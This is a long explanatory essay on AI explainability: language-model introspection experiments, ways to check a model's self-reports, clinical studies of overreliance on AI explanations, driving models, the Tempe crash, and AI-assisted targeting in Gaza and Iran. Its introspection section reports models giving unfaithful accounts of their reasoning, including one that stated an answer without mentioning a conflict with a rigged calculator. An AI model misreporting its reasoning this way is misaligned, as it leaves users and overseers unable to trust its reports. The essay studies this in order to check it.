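The word "volcano" never appears in the prompt, so someone who read only the prompt could not know which concept to name. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran such experiments on Claude models and found that the models could sometimes notice and identify an injected concept. The strongest model did this in about 20% of trials, according to an online summary of the paper. Lindsey also reports that models had some ability to recall earlier internal representations and distinguish them from text they had read.

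In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that the model detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms across many prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered in its trained role as an assistant, which suggests that the ability comes largely from this later training. The model seems to answer "No" by default. An injection activates features that suppress the ones behind this default, which can change the answer to "Yes".

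*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on large open models and found that they could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A hospital could use a warning that something is wrong, but a confident false account of the cause might send staff looking in the wrong place.

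Training can make a model better at naming injected concepts. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that learned to report them, including ones not used in its training. Like the hint experiment, this result shows that developers can teach a model to report a particular kind of internal change, but it doesn't show that the model can report other kinds.

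### The dispute over introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that researchers have been too quick to conclude that language models can introspect. They set two conditions for introspection. A model's report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone does not reveal (privileged access). The model must also represent something about its own representations, such as "I reached this answer by guessing", which they call second-order computation.

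Singh and colleagues first examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. In that experiment, a model read short descriptions of actions, and a probe trained to detect ethical violations sorted the model's activations into two groups. The model then saw examples with their group labels and predicted the groups for new descriptions. It did well, but it could have done so by noticing that one group contained more unethical actions. To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethics labels used to train the probe, so that the groups still came from the activations but no longer matched the ethics of the actions. The model's accuracy fell to about what it would get by always picking the larger group.

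A second version of the experiment used groups that did not come from ethical labels. A simple classifier given only the unprocessed input words predicted these groups at least as well as the language model did. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran an experiment on conflicts between a fact that a model has learned and a false statement in the prompt. A simple classifier given a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the language model's predictions about its own activations. Neither experiment therefore demonstrates privileged access.

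Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection meets the first condition. They object that an injected concept also puts the model in an unusual state. A model that detects only that something is unusual would give the same answers as one that detects interference with its activations.

To test whether models could distinguish an injection from a strange prompt, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection in which the prompt contained an instruction like "You are obsessed with volcanoes". Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had rarely reported an injection in normal trials and had often detected real ones, but they also labelled many of these strange prompts as injections. The only available answers were "injection" and "nothing", so a model that detected the strange prompt had no correct way to report it. When the researchers added a third answer, "the prompt was manipulated", Llama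 performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "nothing".

The researchers couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey used, because it isn't available outside Anthropic. They don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection, and they think developers could probably train a model to distinguish the two kinds of trial. That model still might not meet the second condition. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in an activation became unusually large. It would detect many injections without representing anything about the model's own states.

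For a hospital, the second condition matters less than the first, because even the simple rule would be a useful alarm if it went off at the right times. But the models Singh and colleagues tested could not distinguish a disturbance in their activations from one in the prompt, so an engineer would have to investigate both.

### Checking a self-report

Suppose a model recommends admitting a patient and reports that the low oxygen level was the reason. A doctor can change the oxygen level in the input to normal and run the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, the report is doubtful, though other findings may have been enough on their own to produce it. An engineer with access to the activations can also suppress the features for low oxygen and see whether the recommendation changes. Barez and colleagues list such interventions first among four ways to check self-reports.

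They also recommend comparing a report with other interpretability methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this after rigging a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator. A graph of the model's features, made with a separate method, showed the same thing and indicated that the earlier answer had more influence than the calculator's result.

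A third check is to ask the same question several times in different words. Models can contradict themselves when the wording changes, and may tend to confirm whatever the question suggests. If the model gives low oxygen as its reason when the doctor asks about oxygen, and age when the doctor asks about age, neither report is reliable. Even consistent answers are only weak support, because a model can repeat the same false explanation every time.

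The last check is whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives 100 explanations with 90% confidence, about 90 should agree with experiments on the network. The check requires many explanations that the engineers have already tested, so it assesses the model's reports in general and can't confirm the one about this patient.

A hospital that rents a model without access to its activations can test it by changing the patient's record and rewording questions, but must rely on the developer for other tests. Barez and colleagues consider self-reports useful for suggesting explanations to test and choosing which cases to examine first. They warn against relying on self-reports alone when a model may have a reason to mislead, or when someone needs to show that something is absent. For example, a model's report that it did not use a patient's race can't establish that race had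 no effect.

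## Do explanations help people catch a machine's mistakes?

Even an accurate report of what a model did protects a patient only if the doctor notices the model's mistake. Accepting a machine's wrong advice is called overreliance, or automation bias in some medical studies. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. To test whether explanations reduce overreliance, researchers have to include some advice they know is wrong and show explanations to only some participants.

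### A biased model and a heat map

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes such an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

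The first two cases came without AI advice, to measure how well the clinicians did alone. Six more came with a model's ratings for the three diseases. Three of these used a reasonably accurate model, and three used models that the researchers had deliberately biased. (In a ninth case, according to the medical news outlet The Hospitalist, the advice came from a hypothetical colleague.) About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points:

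| Advice | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, the heat map recovered 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so heat maps may help somewhat or do slight harm. Even a gain of 7.2 points would not make up for the 11.3-point loss.

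One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely for any patient aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university, that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in these patients. To spot the fault, a clinician had to work out that a bright patch over bone meant the model was responding to age.

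The cases were written descriptions, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Half of the AI advice came from biased models, far more than a hospital would knowingly accept. If errors were rarer, clinicians might trust the model more and check it less, but this experiment can't show that.

### Why the same accuracy can hide more missed errors

Jabbour and colleagues reported accuracy separately for good and bad advice. Many studies report only overall accuracy, which can hide a change in the kind of mistakes people make.

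Suppose a machine advises on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. Reviewers check its advice, and whenever they overrule a wrong answer they replace it with the right one. An explanation then makes the reviewers more trusting:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors caught | 30 | 15 |
| Correct answers wrongly overruled | 20 | 5 |
| Correct final answers | 900 + 30 − 20 = 910 | 900 + 15 − 5 = 910 |
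| Machine errors let through | 70 | 85 |

The reviewers' accuracy is 91% with or without the explanation, slightly better than the machine's 90%. But with the explanation, the reviewers accept 15 more of the machine's errors. Overreliance, the share of wrong advice that people accept, rises from 70% to 85%.

Whether that is worse depends on what the mistakes do to patients, so a hospital can't choose between the two groups of reviewers from the 91% alone. If the machine's errors send sick people home, and wrongly overruling it keeps a healthy person in hospital for one night, the trusting reviewers do much more harm. They are safer if the machine's errors are needless admissions and wrongly overruling it sends a sick person home.

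Some studies test people only on cases where the machine's advice is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is one, and it acknowledges this limitation. In such a study, anything that makes people trust the advice more will raise their accuracy, so the result can't show whether explanations help them catch errors.

### Explanations that persuade

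A similar problem affects studies in which the machine is much better than the people it advises. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared earlier experiments that had found benefits from explanations. In one, on predicting dangerously low blood oxygen, people scored an AUC of 0.66 alone and 0.78 with an AI that provided explanations, but the AI alone scored 0.81. The people may have improved only because they deferred to the AI more often.

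Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 people completed each version of each task. Some classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative. Others answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers compared people working alone, people who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and people who also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the recommendation.

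On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time. When they also saw highlights supporting the recommended answer, their accuracy was 88%, not a significant difference. On all three tasks, none of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing just the recommendation and confidence score.

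For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The 1,000-case example has the same pattern, but its numbers were chosen so that the effects cancel exactly.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, explanations raised accuracy by 5% compared with the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these errors without help. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, so a few obvious mistakes may have led them to discount the AI's advice.

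When the AI's confidence was low, the researchers also tried giving people the case for its second most likely answer as well as its first. Making people doubt a recommendation only helps if they can then find the right answer. People agreed with the AI less often on these uncertain cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Participants nevertheless liked some of the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations written by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

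### When a readable model distracts people

The explanations for the reviews came from a separate method, LIME, or from a person. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model is safer, using four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments.

All participants saw the same apartments and the same predictions from a simple formula. Some could read the formula, which used either two or eight inputs, and others could not. Any difference in their estimates therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

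In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box, even though doing so would have improved their accuracy.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who could read the formula stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003, so a difference this large would rarely arise by chance). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, found the same result.

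In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first guesses $800,000, the model predicts $1,200,000 and the person settles on $1,000,000, the weight on the model's prediction is 0.5. This weight was about the same for the two-input formula and the eight-input black box. More importantly, people who could read the formula were now no worse at correcting the price of the strange apartment.

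Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had drawn attention away from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some of the 800 participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The warning improved people's estimates, and among those who received it, seeing the formula made no significant difference. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again did worse than those who didn't.

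The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and a doctor might cope better with a familiar risk score. The results also don't undermine the use of readable models to find faults in advance. The researchers designed the strange apartments by reading the formula and seeing that it gave too much weight to extra bathrooms. The doctors who recognised the asthma rule as dangerous did so at a project meeting, where they had time to discuss it. Someone deciding about one patient has a different task, and a display of the whole model may hinder them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the model's workings until the user asks for them and warning the user when a case is unusual.

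### When checking takes less work than deciding

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that so many explanations had failed because people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the likely benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many will skip the check and accept the AI's advice.

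Researchers tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. For some participants, it also highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the mistake.

In the first study, 340 people solved mazes of different sizes. On small mazes, 10 squares by 10, the highlighted route made no detectable difference to overreliance. The researchers had expected it to help on medium mazes too, but found no clear effect. On large mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance by an estimated 1.74 on the scale of the study's statistical model (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). Following one highlighted route through a large maze is much quicker than searching for a way out.

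The form of the explanation also mattered. Another 170 people got the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information but took much more effort to follow, and people who got them relied on wrong advice about as often as people who got no explanation. In a small follow-up, the display turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this accepted none of the wrong suggestions on average. This suggests that people reject wrong advice when the error is obvious, although the group was tiny.

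In a study of 114 people, overreliance was also lower when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. This is evidence that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort, not only because an explanation makes them trust the machine.

A maze is an unusually favourable case, though, because a highlighted route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. A heat map over a cloudy patch of lung doesn't prove that the patient has pneumonia, since heart failure can also cloud the lungs. The simulated AI's route also showed the error every time, whereas a real model might give a convincing reason for a wrong diagnosis.

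### Mixed results with clinicians

In experiments, explanations don't consistently improve clinicians' performance. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Thirteen measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. This count treats large and small studies alike, and some of the studies that found no effect may have been too small to detect one. Even so, hospitals have little reason to assume from these results that an explanation will help.

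Three of the reviewed studies found that explanations led clinicians to accept wrong advice, which hurt their performance. In two others, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI, as they should. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI systems.

When people see both a prediction and an explanation, the prediction often accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The additional gain from the map was not statistically significant. The study is one of only eight that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

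In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days alone and 15.7 days with the model's prediction. When the model also showed similar parts of images from its training data, the average error was 14.3 days, which was not a significant further improvement, though results differed widely between clinicians. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its predictions.

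One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% with explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians made larger errors with explanations than without. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to have improved, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would improve. With only ten clinicians, the researchers could easily have missed a real pattern.

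Nicolson and colleagues also counted how often clinicians relied on the model when its estimate was better than their own and ignored it when it was worse. This happened 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them. The change was again not significant, but the clinicians became slightly more confident.

A study described in the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* is more encouraging. Clinicians received both right and wrong recommendations, and with explanations they did better on a combined measure of accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. This measure has the same weakness as the 91% in the example, because a gain on right advice could outweigh a loss on wrong advice.

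*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* studied clinicians diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. After wrong AI advice, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with an explanation and 0.056 without one. After correct advice, it rose by an average of 0.409 with an explanation and 0.296 without one. Explanations should ideally have this effect, but the standard errors were large, and a less confident clinician may still give the wrong diagnosis.

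### Fluent arguments for wrong answers

A heat map at least leaves the interpretation to the clinician, whereas a language model can also supply the interpretation, in a paragraph that reads like a colleague's opinion. Only three of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues used language models. The review cites an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which a chatbot did better than physicians on a diagnostic reasoning task, but giving physicians access to the chatbot did not improve their performance. The experiment didn't test the chatbot's explanations separately, so it doesn't show whether they helped or hurt.

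The law questions in the study by Bansal and colleagues better show what a fluent explanation can do, although people rather than the AI wrote the explanations. The researchers took short arguments for the right answers from a test preparation book and wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong ones. When the AI recommended a wrong answer, people who saw the argument for it did worse than people who saw only the AI's confidence score.

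Language models can produce any number of such arguments, as they did when Afolabi and colleagues planted wrong hints in medical exam questions. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) warns that some false statements from these models look correct until someone checks them carefully. Like the written directions through the maze, a long paragraph of medical reasoning may take a doctor nearly as much effort to check as making the diagnosis from scratch.

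### Time and expertise

A clinician needs time to check an explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links overreliance in some studies to time pressure and to explanations that people found highly reassuring. Designers can slow people down, for instance by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures reduced overreliance, but people also accepted less of the correct advice, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An emergency department may not have time for the delay.

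Asking clinicians for their own diagnosis first might take less extra time, since they have to examine the patient anyway. The third apartment experiment suggests that this could help them notice an unusual case, but it didn't test the effect of the order alone. Participants in the earlier experiments had first guessed the model's prediction, which may have moved their own estimates closer to it.

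Expertise can help too, because an explanation helps people notice an error only if they know what a good reason looks like. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. In another, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not non-experts. But expertise is not a dependable safeguard, as one study found that experts who considered the explanations useful performed worse. Less experienced staff may want explanations most. A study by Wysocki and colleagues, cited in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found that explanations supported these staff but also risked overreliance.

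### A claim the doctor can check

An explanation is easier to use if it makes a specific claim about the case. The clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues would have learned much more from "Pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" than from a bright patch over bone. They could have checked it against the chart in seconds and recognised that age alone is a poor reason for the diagnosis. That sentence is harder to produce than a heat map because the program has to identify what the bright patch represents.

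Checking such a claim can also give false reassurance. If a model cites a fever as its reason for diagnosing pneumonia and the chart confirms the fever, the model may not have used it, and the patient may still have heart failure. Checking the route in the maze settled whether the exit was right, but a doctor who confirms the fever still has to look for findings that the explanation left out.

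## What can explanations do in hospitals, cars and weapons?

A doctor often has several minutes to check a model's reason against a patient's chart, and for some decisions a day or more. A driver may have a fraction of a second. Officers who plan a strike in advance can have weeks to check a target, but during a fast campaign they may have only seconds. Even when nobody has time to read an explanation before acting, a record of it can help investigators find the cause of a death afterwards.

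### Marks on a mammogram

Breast screening is one of the few areas where a large trial has tested AI on real patients. In the MASAI trial, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of reading mammograms from about 106,000 women in Sweden. For half the women, two radiologists read every examination, as usual. For the others, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. Two radiologists then read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

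Radiologists using the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. The false alarm rate was about the same.

The program's explanation consists of a score and a location. A radiologist can look at the marked area and judge it herself, which takes much less work than searching the whole image. But the marks don't show why the program found an area suspicious, and they don't help with a cancer the program missed. The trial can't show how much the marks contributed, because it also changed the number of readers and gave them the risk score.

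Researchers are also building systems that explain their predictions in sentences. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe one that predicts which intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. It uses 18 clinical variables, mostly measurements from the first 24 hours, and information from a standard medical vocabulary. A language model then writes an explanation from the prediction's SHAP scores, the patient's clinical notes and a collection of medical facts.

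On stored hospital records, the added vocabulary raised the AUC from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77, depending on the type of model. The written explanations scored 0.807 on measures meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.558 for SHAP's own output. No patient's care depended on the system, so these figures don't show whether it would help anyone.

The design also makes it hard to tell what the explanation describes. The language model reads the clinical notes, but the model that makes the prediction doesn't. If the notes mention that a patient stopped taking his heart medication, the explanation could present this as a reason for his high risk score, although it had no effect on the score. A doctor might still be glad to know about the medication, but if she wrongly concluded that the score already reflected it, she might fail to adjust the risk for it herself.

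### Cars that write a reason beside the planned path

A car at 44 miles an hour travels about 20 metres a second. Most adults read roughly four words a second, so the car covers about 60 metres in the three seconds it takes to read a 12-word explanation. Written reasons for driving decisions are therefore mainly useful to engineers and investigators, though a passenger might want to know why the car has stopped.

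The British company Wayve introduced LINGO-1 in 2023. The model commented on driving scenes but did not control the car, so its comments were a kind of post-hoc explanation. In LINGO-2, which followed in 2024, the same network produces both the commentary and the path that the car follows. This makes the two more likely to agree, but the hint experiments with language models showed that using the same network doesn't guarantee agreement.

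NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that first writes a short explanation of which manoeuvre to make and why, such as slowing down because a cyclist is moving into the lane. A second part of the network then uses that reasoning and the camera images to plan a path. The process takes about a tenth of a second, which is fast enough to control a car.

A program translates the path into simple actions, such as "slow down" or "turn left", and checks whether they match the actions in the written reasoning. NVIDIA rewarded the model for matches during training and reports that this stage improved agreement by 37%. A relative gain of that size would raise agreement from, say, 60% of scenes to 82%, and the car's actions would still differ from the written reasoning in the other 18%.

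Even perfect agreement on this test would not show that the stated reason is the real one. Suppose the car slows for a cyclist but the text mentions a red light further on. The text and the path match because both have the car slowing down. As with any self-report, an engineer would have to rerun the model, in this case on a simulated scene without the red light, to find out whether the light mattered.

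Another way to score a driving model is to check its action and reason together. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for this called the Joint F1 score. The paper's model takes a dashboard camera image and selects from four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and 21 reasons. Only 33 action-reason pairs count as sensible. For example, "stop" can go with "traffic sign" but not with "road is clear".

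For each scene, the score compares the model's pairs with those in the human labels. The usual formula for an F1 score is

F1 = 2 × correct pairs / (2 × correct pairs + wrong pairs + missed pairs)

Suppose the labels for a scene are "stop, traffic light" and "stop, pedestrian", and the model gives "stop, traffic light" and "stop, car". It has one correct pair, one wrong pair and one missed pair, so it scores 2 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. The model would have scored perfectly on the action alone. Hosseini Azad and colleagues report that their model explained its decisions more accurately than earlier models on two collections of driving scenes.

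A high Joint F1 score shows that the model's reasons match the ones people would have given, but it doesn't show that they are faithful. In this model the reason can't have influenced the action, because the network computes its four action probabilities first and then passes them to the part that selects reasons. Both parts use the same processed image, so the reason isn't entirely made up. Some reasons also fit too many actions to reveal much. "Solid line on the left" counts as a sensible reason for moving forward, stopping and turning right.

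### What the logs showed in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. It could not explain its decisions, but it had recorded what its sensors detected and how its software labelled each object. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, used these logs to reconstruct the last seconds:

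| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Changed the label to "other" and treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Changed the label to "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | Found that she was in the car's path and that a collision was likely |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

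The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away. The software failed to predict her path because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified it. After each change, it treated her as something that had just appeared. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing the road away from a marked crossing.

The pause between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds was deliberate. Because the system raised many false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard and relied on the operator to step in. She had been looking down at her phone for most of the preceding seconds. The safety board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor.

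The logs didn't show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. To find out, investigators would have needed to look inside the network that assigned the labels. Even without that answer, they could find faults for Uber to fix, such as the lost position history, the delay and the missing provision for pedestrians. But they needed Uber's engineers to explain how the software used the labels, because the changing labels in the log would have meant little to them without knowing that each change erased the position history.

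A faithful written explanation could still have misled a reader here. At 2.6 seconds, "There is a stationary bicycle ahead" would have correctly described the software's state, but Herzberg was walking into the car's path.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

Some of what the public knows about weapons systems comes from militaries, and much of the rest comes from unnamed sources. The Israeli military said in November 2023 that it used a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") to produce targets quickly in Gaza. The more serious claims come from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

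According to these officers, a system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point it marked as many as 37,000 of them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said the army did not require them to check why the system had chosen someone or to examine the underlying intelligence, although the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the choices were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

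The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that analysts must check each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the military has not published the system's records. If the officers' account is right, an explanation on the screen would have made little difference, because nobody can check it against phone records and surveillance reports in 20 seconds.

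### Maven in the Iran war

The US military's main targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that it grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, who described at a Palantir conference how Maven was used in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. He said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield, identified which unit was best placed to strike a target, and proposed how to carry out the attack.

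Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has confirmed that his command uses AI but says that humans make the final decisions to strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. His statement doesn't show how much the humans check. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff prepared many of these targets beforehand and worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on any one target.

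Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted that human approval is enough to ensure control. A commentary in Lawfare argues that AI lets an operator attack more targets and so multiplies the harm from bad data. It adds that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and lacks only the institutional commitment.

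### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first suggested that Iran had done it. But Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a US Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime there.

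Satellite images also show that the school building had been separate from the neighbouring military base for years. It stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's parallel military force. Amnesty International says the wall between the school and the base was built between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that separate entrances appeared by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible by 2017. The school had its own website.

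Almost everything known about how the school became a target comes from anonymous officials. According to Futurism, they told the New York Times that Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Bloomberg's sources gave the same account.

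The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that didn't show the school. That is hard to reconcile with a commercial image from 2018, which showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

Sources disagree about the part AI played. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officers and others familiar with the campaign blamed the people who compile target lists. They said the compound had probably been on a list the military had built over decades, while AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets. Officials also told the New York Times that AI was an unlikely cause, according to Gizmodo.

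Bloomberg's sources gave a different emphasis in September, saying that the site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, was entered into Maven with other potential targets and came out among those recommended for the first day. The sources thought some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on the software and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this.

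Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. According to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, later said that Bloomberg's reporting was wrong and that human error was the likely cause, but that people should wait for the final investigation.

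These accounts can be combined. People may have failed to update the record, and others may then have skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it. That would be both human error and overreliance on a machine, and it wouldn't require an AI to have picked out the school on its own. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the published reporting doesn't establish that an AI did.

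Claims about Claude, Anthropic's language model, need similar care because accounts of its role differ. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller job, scanning and summarising documents. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) calls one published description of Claude's role inaccurate.

### A faithful reason that was false

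Suppose Maven had shown an officer why it recommended the site: "Listed as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility." That explanation would have been faithful and plausible, but false. Tests of faithfulness can't detect this kind of error, because it was in the data before any model used them.

The officer would have learned more from a line such as "Classified ten years ago; no analyst has confirmed it since; latest image seven years old." Anyone who read that could have asked for a new image. Producing the line requires no insight into a neural network, because a program only has to store the date and source of each fact and display them beside the recommendation.

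There was time to check the targets again. According to Albergotti's sources, human reviewers would normally have done this in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked to have software compare new and old satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone did. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit targets planned in advance differs from responding to an attack, which leaves no time to plan.

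The people most likely to ask such questions had mostly gone. Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the Minab site, and the rules didn't require such a review.

Sankar says one person can now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks. With a 40-hour week, that cuts 4,000 hours of work to four. The claim comes from the company that sells the software, and Sankar also says the tools make safety checks more consistent. But if the figure is roughly right, the military has removed thousands of hours in which someone might have noticed a playground.

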